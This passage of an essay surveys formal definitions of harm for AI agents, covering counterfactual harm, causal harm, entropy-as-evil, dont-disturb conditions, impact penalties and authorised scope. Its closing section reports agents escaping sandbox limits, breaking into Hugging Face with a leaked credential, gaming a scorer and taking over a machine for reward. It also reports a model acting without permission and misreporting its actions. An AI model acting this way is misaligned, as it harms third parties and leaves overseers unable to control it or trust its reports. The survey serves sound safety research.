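Richens and colleagues also applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model of how patients respond to different doses, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in a patient's symptoms, and the default was no drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a λ of 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, small gains in effect bring large increases in harm. Lower doses could therefore halve the expected harm with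 a 0.2% loss of effect, or reduce it by 90% with a 2% loss.

These figures are impressive, but they were calculated from a model. "Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug. The utility function leaves out side effects, which a psychiatrist would consider when choosing a dose.

### Why adjusting the score is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that no objective without counterfactuals avoids needless harm in every environment. They call such an objective factual, because its score depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. For example, a hospital could leave its system's algorithm alone and deduct extra points whenever a patient dies after taking the cure-or-kill drug. The deduction would work for these two drugs, but not in every environment.

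In the theorem, an action is "strictly harmful" if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem states that for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising that objective can mean choosing a strictly harmful action. Retraining the system in the changed environment does not prevent this.

The proof constructs pairs of environments in which each action has the same probability of leading to each outcome. The environments differ only in who suffers the bad outcomes. In one, a drug mostly kills people who would have recovered without it, while in the other, most of the people who die after taking it would have died anyway. A factual objective gives the drug the same score in both, and so ranks it the same way against an equally effective rival. But the drug does more harm than its rival in one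 environment and less in the other, so the ranking must be wrong in at least one of them.

The theorem assumes that harm means loss against a fixed default action, so anyone who rejects that definition can reject the conclusion. It also assumes that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, and that the best possible result of any of these actions, including the default, is better than the worst possible result of any other. Most real decisions satisfy these last two conditions. However, the theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, not that anyone is likely to encounter it. It also counts an objective as harmful even if the harmful action only ties for the best score.

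Richens and colleagues prove that harm-penalised utility never has this fault for any positive λ, but this is because their agent already knows the causal model. The environments in the proof produce identical data, so an agent learning from data alone could not tell which one it was in, whatever its objective.

### Harm as a fall below a default level

Beckers and colleagues start with what counts as a cause. On the simplest test, a spark caused a fire if there would have been no fire without the spark. Batman's heart attack fails this "but-for" test, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. They therefore use a more generous test that Halpern, one of the three, developed in earlier work. It lets us keep some facts fixed as they actually were while imagining that the event didn't happen. The cannonball did not actually kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we keep that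 fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

Their definition combines this test with a utility for each outcome and a default utility. It has three conditions:

- *H1*: the person's actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- *H2*: for some alternative to the event, the event rather than that alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
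- *H3*: the actual outcome is no better than the one that the same alternative would really have led to.

An event harms someone if it satisfies H1 and H2, and *strictly* harms them if it also satisfies H3. H2 uses the more generous test of causation. H3 does not allow holding facts fixed, so it works like the ordinary counterfactual comparison.

If the default is that Batman is alive, his heart attack strictly harmed him. His death puts him below that default, and the heart attack caused it. He would also have been dead without the heart attack, so H3 holds too.

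When Batman keeps the golf clubs, H2 is satisfied because his decision causes Robin to go without. But nothing in the story suggests that Robin was entitled to expect any clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at having none. Robin is not below that default, so H1 fails and Batman has not harmed him. If Batman is instead a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddie, at the start of every season, the default is plausibly that Robin gets clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them.

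In a similar example, Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default includes a tip, so Batman's decision leaves the waiter worse off than the default. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, his decision is harmless. Beckers and colleagues point out that the golf club and tipping examples have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. When they do, only the default determines whether Batman does harm.

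Their car example uses all three conditions. A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. The manufacturer's standard allows ten seconds for a driver to take over, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the other car and injured him much more severely. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and the default utility is 1.

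Bob is below the default, so H1 holds. For H2, we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car and suppose that it did not steer into the fence either. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury. On the road, the car could not have avoided both, which is why H3 is needed. If the car had really done nothing, Bob's utility would have been 0, which is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

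Bob disagrees, claiming that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved round the obstacle and returned to his lane. If he is right and we add "alert Bob" to the car's options, one of those options would have left him unhurt. H3 is then satisfied, and the car strictly harmed him. The definition does not settle the dispute between Bob and the manufacturer, but it identifies what they disagree about: whether alerting the driver belongs among the car's options, and what Bob would have done if alerted.

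Checking every option on the list also avoids a problem the philosophers had with the nearest alternative. The Joker with the tear gas could have left Batman alone, and compared with that option, he harmed Batman.

H2 mentions a better outcome because causing a person to fall below the default is not always harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of an operation that can offer only temporary relief from a disease, where the default is to be alive and healthy. Even a successful operation leaves the patient below that default, but it would be wrong to say that the surgeon harmed him, because no better outcome was available.

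### What each group says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens's definition, an agent's default action can never count as harmful. Their example is a patient harmed by a very rare reaction to a correctly prescribed medicine. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took it by prescribing the medicine, so the formula compares the prescription with itself and gives a harm of zero.

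Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to have done. If someone asks whether the medicine harmed the patient, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is then above zero. If a doctor neglects to give the standard treatment, the natural default is that treatment. They compare this with measuring how well a drug works, which also requires specifying a comparison.

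This answers the objection to the formula. But in each of their examples they pick the default that matches an intuition about the case, and they say they have no general method for choosing one. A machine would not have such an intuition about a new case, so someone would also have to teach it how to choose a default.

The groups also disagree about preemption. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Under the basic formula, Alice does Bob no harm, because he would have lost the clubs anyway. Richens and colleagues therefore have a second version, which counts only effects along chosen causal paths. This version ignores the robbery's effect on Eve, so Alice counts as having harmed Bob.

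Richens and colleagues do not use this version every time. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, who cannot reach him, shoots him to spare him the pain. The cases have the same causal model, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery and include it in the shooting. They think that there are different kinds of harm, and that whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which kind is meant. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which causal paths to count gives the modeller an extra way to tailor the result. The objection seems fair, because the shared causal model gives no basis for choosing different paths in the two cases.

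Richens and colleagues have several counterexamples of their own. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to try to rescue him. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried to help, a different sniper would have shot the soldier, so the officer could not have saved him. But under Beckers and colleagues' definition, one can imagine the rescue while holding fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire. The soldier then lives, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him. Holding a fact fixed in this way also gave the right answer about Batman's heart attack.

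In another counterexample, Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and Eve replaces it. If the default is that Bob has $1, he ends up no worse than the default, so H1 fails and, under the definition, Alice did not harm him. Raising the default would avoid this, but it would have to rise with the amount Alice stole, and it is hard to see why Bob should expect more money than he started with.

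The rival definition also makes the two drugs equally harmful, which loses a difference that doctors care about. Richens and colleagues object that the cure-or-nothing drug counts as harmful whenever it fails a patient whom the cure-or-kill drug would have saved, because the definition considers every available option. In their model, 16 patients in 100 are resistant, not robust and not allergic, and so fit this description (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16). The cure-or-kill drug also harms 16 in 100 on this definition: the 20 who are allergic, minus 4 who would have died whatever the doctor did. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to depend on circumstances, so they could restore the difference by lowering the default for patients who would die untreated, but that would bring back the comparison with no treatment.

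Richens and colleagues also object that the rival definition is hard to compute. Applying it requires checking every alternative action with every set of facts that might be held fixed, and computer scientists know of no efficient general method for such problems. Beckers and colleagues concede this but expect most models of harm to have only a few variables with a few values each, so that one can check every possibility. That is reasonable for a court investigating a single car crash, but not for the aripiprazole model, where the dose can take any value in a range, or for most systems that learn from large amounts of data.

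### What a trial cannot show

No trial, however large, could establish the figure of 0.1 for the cure-or-kill drug. A randomised trial would show that 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients survive. The harm depends on how many of the patients who died after taking the drug would have lived without it, and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

Richens and colleagues get 0.1 by assuming that allergy and robustness are independent. If only robust patients were allergic, then of every 100 patients the drug would kill 20 who would otherwise have lived, and the harm would be 0.2. If only patients who were not robust were allergic, the harm would be 0. The trial would have the same results in all three cases, so the harm is not identifiable from the data, as statisticians put it. Survival rates show only that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The cure-or-nothing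 drug has the same survival rates and therefore the same range, so the calculated harms differ only because the two drugs are described as working differently.

Two doctors who base prescriptions on expected harm may read the same trials but choose different drugs because they believe different causal models. No further trial of the same kind will show who is right, so one could object that doctors should not prescribe on this basis. A defender of the definition can answer that other evidence is available. A post-mortem can often show whether a patient died from an allergic reaction or from the disease, and pharmacologists may know enough about a drug to rule out that it kills anyone. This answer works where people understand the mechanism well, but much less well for a system that has learned its predictions from thousands of patient records.

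Richens and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to know the true causal model in complex settings. They suggest using the highest harm consistent with the data, which ensures that the agent never accepts a worse ratio of harm to benefit than its designers allow. But the highest possible harm is 0.2 for both drugs, so both get the same penalty and the agent is again indifferent between them. The aripiprazole result also depends on an untestable assumption, that some of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same without the drug and so cancels out of the comparison.

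Some later researchers have looked for assumptions that are easier to defend. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of answers and require the expert to choose from it. The shortlists can make experts more accurate on average, but they sometimes leave out the right answer. The system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the shortlist. The baseline is a human working unaided, the same one used by the family of the patient with the missed tumour.

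Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening a list of answers never causes an expert to choose a wrong one, as long as the right answer is still on the list. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert would have been right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer. Researchers can count these cases before anyone uses the system, using records of experts working alone. But no experiment can check the assumption, because it compares what the same person would do with two different lists at the same moment. A weaker assumption about the success rates of experts in general can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

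Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on data from people sorting photographs obscured by noise into 16 categories. One dataset had 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another had 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using shortlists. Under the stronger assumption, every system that shortened the list did some harm. When the researchers set a limit of one harmed answer in 100, the most accurate systems exceeded it. A hospital might also have to choose between the system that makes the fewest mistakes and one that rarely leads a doctor to miss a diagnosis they would have got right alone. Evidence from noisy photographs cannot show how large that trade-off would be. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a hospital could not do.

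An outside observer has a similar problem in working out what an AI system expects its own actions to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a system acts on an internal causal model which correctly predicts the results of its decisions. Even so, many different internal models would produce the same behaviour, so an observer can narrow down how much harm the system expects to cause but usually can't determine it. A system that knows the survival rates and prescribes the cure-or-kill drug might expect it to kill nobody who would otherwise have lived, or as many as 20 such people in 100. (The limits that Bellot and colleagues print for expected harm need correcting. They give the maximum harm where both decisions always succeed, although by the paper's own definition the harm is then zero.)

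### What the modeller has to supply

Better data would help with some of these difficulties, but neither definition can be applied until someone chooses a list of options, a utility function and a default.

Changing only the options in a model can change whether an act counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from Shiffrin in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast-moving river and accidentally breaks her arm. If Veronica's only options were this rescue and leaving Betty to drown, the rescue did not harm her. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, Veronica harmed Betty if the default is that Betty is safe and uninjured, but not if the default is that she drowns. Beckers and colleagues find drowning quite defensible as the default, since Betty presumably cared only about getting out alive.

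The utility function depends on whose view of a good outcome it represents. Richens and colleagues use the affected person's preferences. Beckers and colleagues usually do the same, but they would consider using a parent's utility function to decide whether refusing a child ice cream harms the child.

Both definitions also leave the default open. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it, and expect reasonable people to disagree, for example about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people turn a disagreement about harm into one about a stated number.

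The family and the hospital could both apply either definition correctly and still disagree about whether the system caused harm, because they would choose different defaults. With Richens's formula, the family would make a human diagnosis the default action, and the missed tumour would count as a harm. The hospital would make its approved system the default, and the expected harm would be zero for every patient because the formula would be comparing the system with itself. With Beckers and colleagues' definition, the family would set the default utility at survival, while the hospital would set it low enough to allow for the system's occasional failures.

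## Badness as disorder or as change to the world

Both formal definitions of harm need somebody's utility function. A programmer might hope to avoid choosing one by looking only at the state of the world. If a virus scrambles a computer's memory or a robot breaks a vase, the programmer can describe the change without deciding whose life went worse or what makes a life go well. Some researchers have therefore tried to define bad behaviour as an increase in disorder, and others as a change that the agent's task did not require.

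### Evil as rising entropy

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders wanted a way to judge actions inside computer systems, where the agents and the things they act on usually have no feelings. Floridi and Sanders (1999), in *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*, treat an action as something that takes a system from one state to another. Someone first ranks the system's possible states by how much "entropy" they contain. The ranking then determines what kind of action it is:

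- A *good* action lowers entropy from every state in which it can start.
- An *evil* action raises entropy from at least one such state.
- A *benign* action always leaves entropy at the same level.

The difference between "every" and "at least one" is deliberate. Floridi and Sanders think that one bad instance is enough to make an action evil, whereas a good action has to be good every time. (In symbols, they call an action evil if it can take some state x to a state x′ with x ≤ x′. Read literally, this makes even an action that changes nothing evil, since x ≤ x, but their prose says that the later state is "larger".)

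Because of this asymmetry, very many actions count as evil. Deleting a file usually removes something unneeded, but on some disk it would destroy the only copy of a thesis, so deletion in general counts as evil. Judging a particular deletion requires describing the action more narrowly, as deleting this file from this disk.

Floridi and Sanders apply the definition to a computer virus. They measure a computer's entropy as the number of bits in which its actual program state differs from its specified state. If the specified state is 1011 and the computer holds 1011, entropy is 0. A virus that changes the contents to 1001 raises entropy to 1, and one that changes them to 0001 raises it to 2. A virus can affect the computer only by altering its program state, so it counts as evil even while it is dormant. Floridi and Sanders attach little importance to the exact count, because a single wrong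 bit in certain places could have unpredictable consequences.

The example works because the specification describes how the computer ought to be. But if a manufacturer specifies that a phone should send its owner's contacts to advertisers, software that sends them raises no entropy because it matches the specification, while a patch that blocks the transmission raises it.

Floridi and Sanders call the evaluation of computer systems "naturally subjective" and warn that, without a prior view of good and bad structure, the definition of an entropy-increasing action could become circular. They offer two possible rankings for a program that eavesdrops on messages. The first counts the intercepted messages, so reading ten pizza adverts is worse than reading one medical report. The second treats one state as worse than another only if it includes all the messages intercepted in that state and some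 more, so it does not rank the adverts against the report.

The same act can also count as good or evil depending on how states are ranked. For example, a child throws a stone through the windscreen of a car at a rubbish tip. The child has raised entropy and done evil if Floridi and Sanders rank states by the windscreen's intrinsic worth as an object, but has helped with recycling and done good if they rank them by its capacity to become something else. They call their treatment "absurdly naïve", partly because it ignores what the child intended.

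The ranking is much like an inverted utility function, except that it need not represent any particular person's interests. Once people have agreed on it, they can calculate whether an action was evil. This is useful inside a computer with an agreed specification, but at the rubbish tip people would argue about the ranking itself. *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2001) states that such a ranking "encapsulates human value judgement".

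In the same paper they prefer the word "damage" to "harm", because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system. They define an evil action as one that can damage its patient "severely and unnecessarily", and the patient can be a file or a program. So they still ask who or what is worse off, but they accept many more answers. Deciding whether damage is unnecessary also takes judgement. Someone who wipes a disk before selling it damages the data severely, and whether the damage is necessary depends on how much the seller's privacy matters.

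### A threshold on what one can observe

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders extended their approach from actions to agents. They begin by choosing a level of abstraction, which is the set of features, or "observables", used to describe a system. They define morality as a threshold on those observables. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The proposal suits software because software's observables are often numbers. They deliberately set aside whether the agent has a mind, free will or responsibility.

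For example, if the observable is the hourly dose from a hospital drug pump and the threshold is 10 millilitres, a pump that once delivers 11 would count as evil under the definition, even if the patient needed 11. Somebody has to choose both the observable and the threshold, and the definition does not specify who.

The family and the hospital could therefore have the same dispute about the threshold. The hospital would apply it to the yearly rate of missed tumours, while the family would apply it to each scan. By the family's standard, nearly every radiologist with a long career would count as evil.

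Critics have questioned other parts of the approach. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* disputes the use of threshold functions and changes of state to characterise artificial systems as moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) objects that Floridi and Sanders say little about whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They would presumably reply that they separate an agent's morality from its responsibility, so one can call the pump evil and still blame the engineer. But this does not establish when the engineer stops being to blame.

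*Good*, an abstract from Xi'an Jiaotong University, objects more broadly to identifying entropy with evil. It argues that excluding all entropy would end change in nature, make thought rigid and lead to autocracy in society. The 1999 paper partly answers this objection, since its "entropy" is whatever ranking someone chooses, and the recycling ranking runs against the thermodynamic meaning of the word. A person who values change could rank stagnation as the state with more entropy. But the word "entropy" then adds nothing to the definition, because the chosen ranking alone decides what is evil.

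### Conditions that an agent must not disturb

Weld and Etzioni had already tried a more modest approach in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), in which people list the things that matter and the agent checks its plans against the list. They wanted to apply Asimov's law to "softbots", or software robots. In one example, a user orders a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

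Their agent plans a sequence of actions before it starts, and it must respect two kinds of condition. A *dont-disturb* condition must not become false at any point through the agent's actions. For instance, every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk. A *restore* condition may become false temporarily, but if it was true at the start, it must be true again at the end. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them must compress them again afterwards.

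Dont-disturb conditions override orders, so the softbot must refuse an order to free up space if it can do so only by destroying files. Orders override restore conditions, however, because Weld and Etzioni think a direct command matters more than tidiness.

Before adding an action to its plan, the agent tests each effect of the action against each dont-disturb condition. If there is a conflict, the agent can go ahead if the effect was already true at the start, prevent the effect from occurring, make the condition true in some other way, or leave the action out. Suppose the softbot is considering deleting a paper that exists only on the disk. The paper has not already been deleted, and the deletion command's effect cannot be prevented, so the softbot must either copy the paper to tape first or leave it alone.

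Both kinds of condition use the world at the moment of the command as their baseline. If a condition requires certain files to be private and one of them is already public, the agent must not expose any others but need not make that one private. With this baseline, dont-disturb conditions can never conflict with one another, because the agent can satisfy all of them by changing nothing.

The agent needs no theory of well-being, but people have to write the list of what it should protect. Weld and Etzioni see this partly as a strength, because builders who engineered safety into an agent's reactions would have to re-engineer it for every user with a different notion of harm. But the agent protects only what is on the list. It also has to know the complete state of the world and be the only thing that changes it, conditions that seldom hold outside a simulation.

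Weld and Etzioni do not claim to have found the right way to represent harm, and they give examples that their conditions do not cover. For instance, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the agent would also need a rule against breaking more eggs than necessary. They consider extending the conditions to actions by other people, as the second half of Asimov's law would require. But they foresee the same endless search for danger that Moor does, and expect users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

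*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots from images and verbal instructions, still uses a hand-written list. It monitors contact with protected objects, excessive movement of other objects, signs of spilling and "do-not-disturb" violations. Software agents still tidy up too much. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), excessive clean-up is one of four scenario types that together account for 62% of the most serious violations.

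### A penalty on impact

An impact measure is a penalty on how much an agent changes its surroundings, meant to prevent damage without listing every kind of damage. Researchers developed these measures for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to prefer the ones that earn more reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general formula. An agent that takes action aₜ in state sₜ receives

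r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The deviation d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how much d counts.

Suppose that an agent has to cross a room and a vase stands in the shortest path. Walking round it takes only slightly longer, so the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the time saved. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. The designers therefore do not need to specify in the formula which effects they want. However, the agent will also break the vase if the reward for crossing the room quickly is large enough.

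One simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can never get back, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking another ninety-nine costs nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)}

The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 0 if the agent cannot reach x and 1 if it is already there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, so it adds to the penalty.

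*Attainable utility preservation* considers other goals in place of other states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that a serious accident gets in the way of many goals at once. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if its designers have specified the task wrongly and need to correct it later. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each representing some other goal, and the penalty for action a in state s is

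Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide this sum by a scaling factor, multiply it by a weight λ and subtract the result from the task reward.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized as much for gaining ability as for losing it. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, since it can pursue none while switched off. A penalty on losses alone would allow this, and the designers could then no longer correct the agent.

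### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. In another, a vase moves along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off.

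The *starting state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. If the customer eats the sushi, the starting state becomes unreachable, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away first. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But the vase breaks in that world, so an agent that rescues it receives a penalty at every step the vase stays intact. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. If the penalty is 1 per step, an agent that rescues the vase and keeps it safe for 18 steps ends with 50 − 18 = 32, while one that puts it back, so that it breaks after 4 steps, ends with 50 − 4 = 46.

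The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent can leave it there without penalty, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

With relative reachability, in the version that counts the time needed to reach each state, the agents learned to behave as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
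|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the customer | Rescues it |
| Inaction | Leaves it alone | Rescues it, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Rescues it |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where 1 is the best possible score, so the badly chosen baselines caused the bad behaviour. The penalty helped in a third world, where the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which the agent cannot retrieve it. Without a penalty the agent took that path and scored 0, but with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty it scored close to 1 with every baseline.

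To set β, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted. The agent never saw this measure, but the measure determined how cautious the agent was. A designer who already had such a measure for a real kitchen could simply reward the agent for scoring well on it.

Choosing a baseline also means making assumptions about what is worth preserving, and these are reasonable in a tidy factory but not in a burning house. According to Turner and colleagues, a designer who uses the starting state baseline assumes that the world already suits people's goals when the agent arrives. One who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way serve those goals, and one who uses the stepwise version assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

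The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. The remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing after its latest action, and compare that with what would have happened if it had skipped that action too. This requires a good model of the world.

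Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent is then not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilt in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they see no easy way to define such a default for every task. Richens and colleagues had the same trouble choosing a default action for their formula.

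The stepwise baseline never penalizes inaction. An eldercare robot that stands by while its owner chokes receives no penalty, but it may be penalized for the consequences of pressing the alarm. An impact measure can therefore express part of the duty not to cause damage, but none of the duty to help.

### What the penalty still has to be told

Turner and colleagues tested their measure in five small worlds, each with one possible side effect, such as bumping into a person or pushing a crate into a corner. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals carried no information about which side effects the designers wanted to avoid. Only five of these goals were needed to discourage the side effects. This is good evidence that, at least in these worlds, an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together.

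The designer still has to choose λ, and the test results depend heavily on that choice. Reaching the goal square earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing on any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore exactly 1, so the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task. The simplest version of the method also failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, and after one step the agent could still disable the switch, so the measured difference was small.

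These worlds had only a few squares, and calculating relative reachability exactly means checking every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die, and concluded that both measures needed further research before they could work in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to that game with a single auxiliary reward. A neural network derived this reward from random exploration, so nobody had to choose it by hand.

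More recent work keeps the basic design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the same three baselines, adopts stepwise inaction and penalises only negative changes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable utility penalty to agents built on language models, but people still supply the baseline action, the scoring functions and the acceptable rate of bad outcomes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) relates the same concern to agents that use software tools. It compares ways of training them on examples of actions they must not take, which somebody has to choose. None of the trained versions learned to ask the user when a contact was ambiguous.

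A baseline for impact is also not a standard of good performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that researchers who study side effects use baselines to constrain an agent, not to evaluate how well it does. The same paper describes a proposal by Kosoy that does set a standard, which is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

Finally, the designer has to decide what counts as a different state of the world. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so its penalties depend on how finely the designer describes each object. Suppose a kitchen contains an heirloom vase, which is either intact or broken, and a fridge magnet, which is either lost for good or in one of 1,000 positions on the door. There are 2 × 1,001 = 2,002 possible states. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the 1,001 states in which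 the vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5 in the version that ignores travel time. If it drops the magnet down a drain, it can no longer reach the 2,000 states in which the magnet is on the door, so the penalty is nearly 1.

By this measure, losing the magnet is about twice as bad as breaking the heirloom. A designer could reverse the result by recording only whether the magnet is on the door, but would have to know already that the magnet's exact position doesn't matter. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight that the agent could learn from human feedback. The penalty would then include the value judgements that an impact measure might have seemed to avoid.

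## Bad behaviour as broken instructions or bad intentions

The designer of an impact penalty has to decide how much an heirloom vase matters compared with a fridge magnet. A company that runs thousands of agents would rather not make that decision about everything they might touch, so developers increasingly define misbehaviour as acting outside an authorised scope. This scope is the set of actions that the agent's developer, operator or user has permitted.

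Suppose a traveller allows an agent to spend up to £500 on a flight, and it books a much better one for £600. The traveller may be delighted, but the agent has still exceeded its scope. The traveller set the limit in advance, so we can judge this without a theory of well-being or a causal model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they got round both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass.

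OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions of the company's own agents "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI judged them by the purpose of the exercises. According to its technical report, the company wanted to know whether a model could find and exploit the weakness itself, and an agent that obtains the answer some other way does not show this.

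Three outside researchers, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research, also examined the case, working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on any of the exercises within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

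Nobody had to measure harm to make these judgements. The agents would still have been outside their scope if the break-in had led Hugging Face to repair its security flaws and left the company better off. At least one agent noticed the problem. In reasoning that OpenAI published, it describes using a leaked credential to attack Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but also notes that the goal is a solution.

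The boundary had been less clear during training. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI admits in its technical report that such rewards can reinforce out-of-scope behaviour, and that the boundary is hard to draw because developers often want agents to find shortcuts. A shop that forbids its staff to pressure customers but pays them only by commission has a similar difficulty saying what it authorised. OpenAI based its verdict on the scope it intended, which was narrower than the conduct it had rewarded.

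### A model that did not stay in scope

Two months later, OpenAI applied the same standard to a product. It shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* lists the failures behind this judgement: the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

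OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. Jain's statement does not give a numerical threshold for failure. The decision also involved a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope against pushing through obstacles. An agent that asks permission before every step will rarely exceed its scope, but few people would pay for it. The definition of authorised scope does not settle how much overstepping to tolerate in return for finished work, because that is a judgement about what matters.

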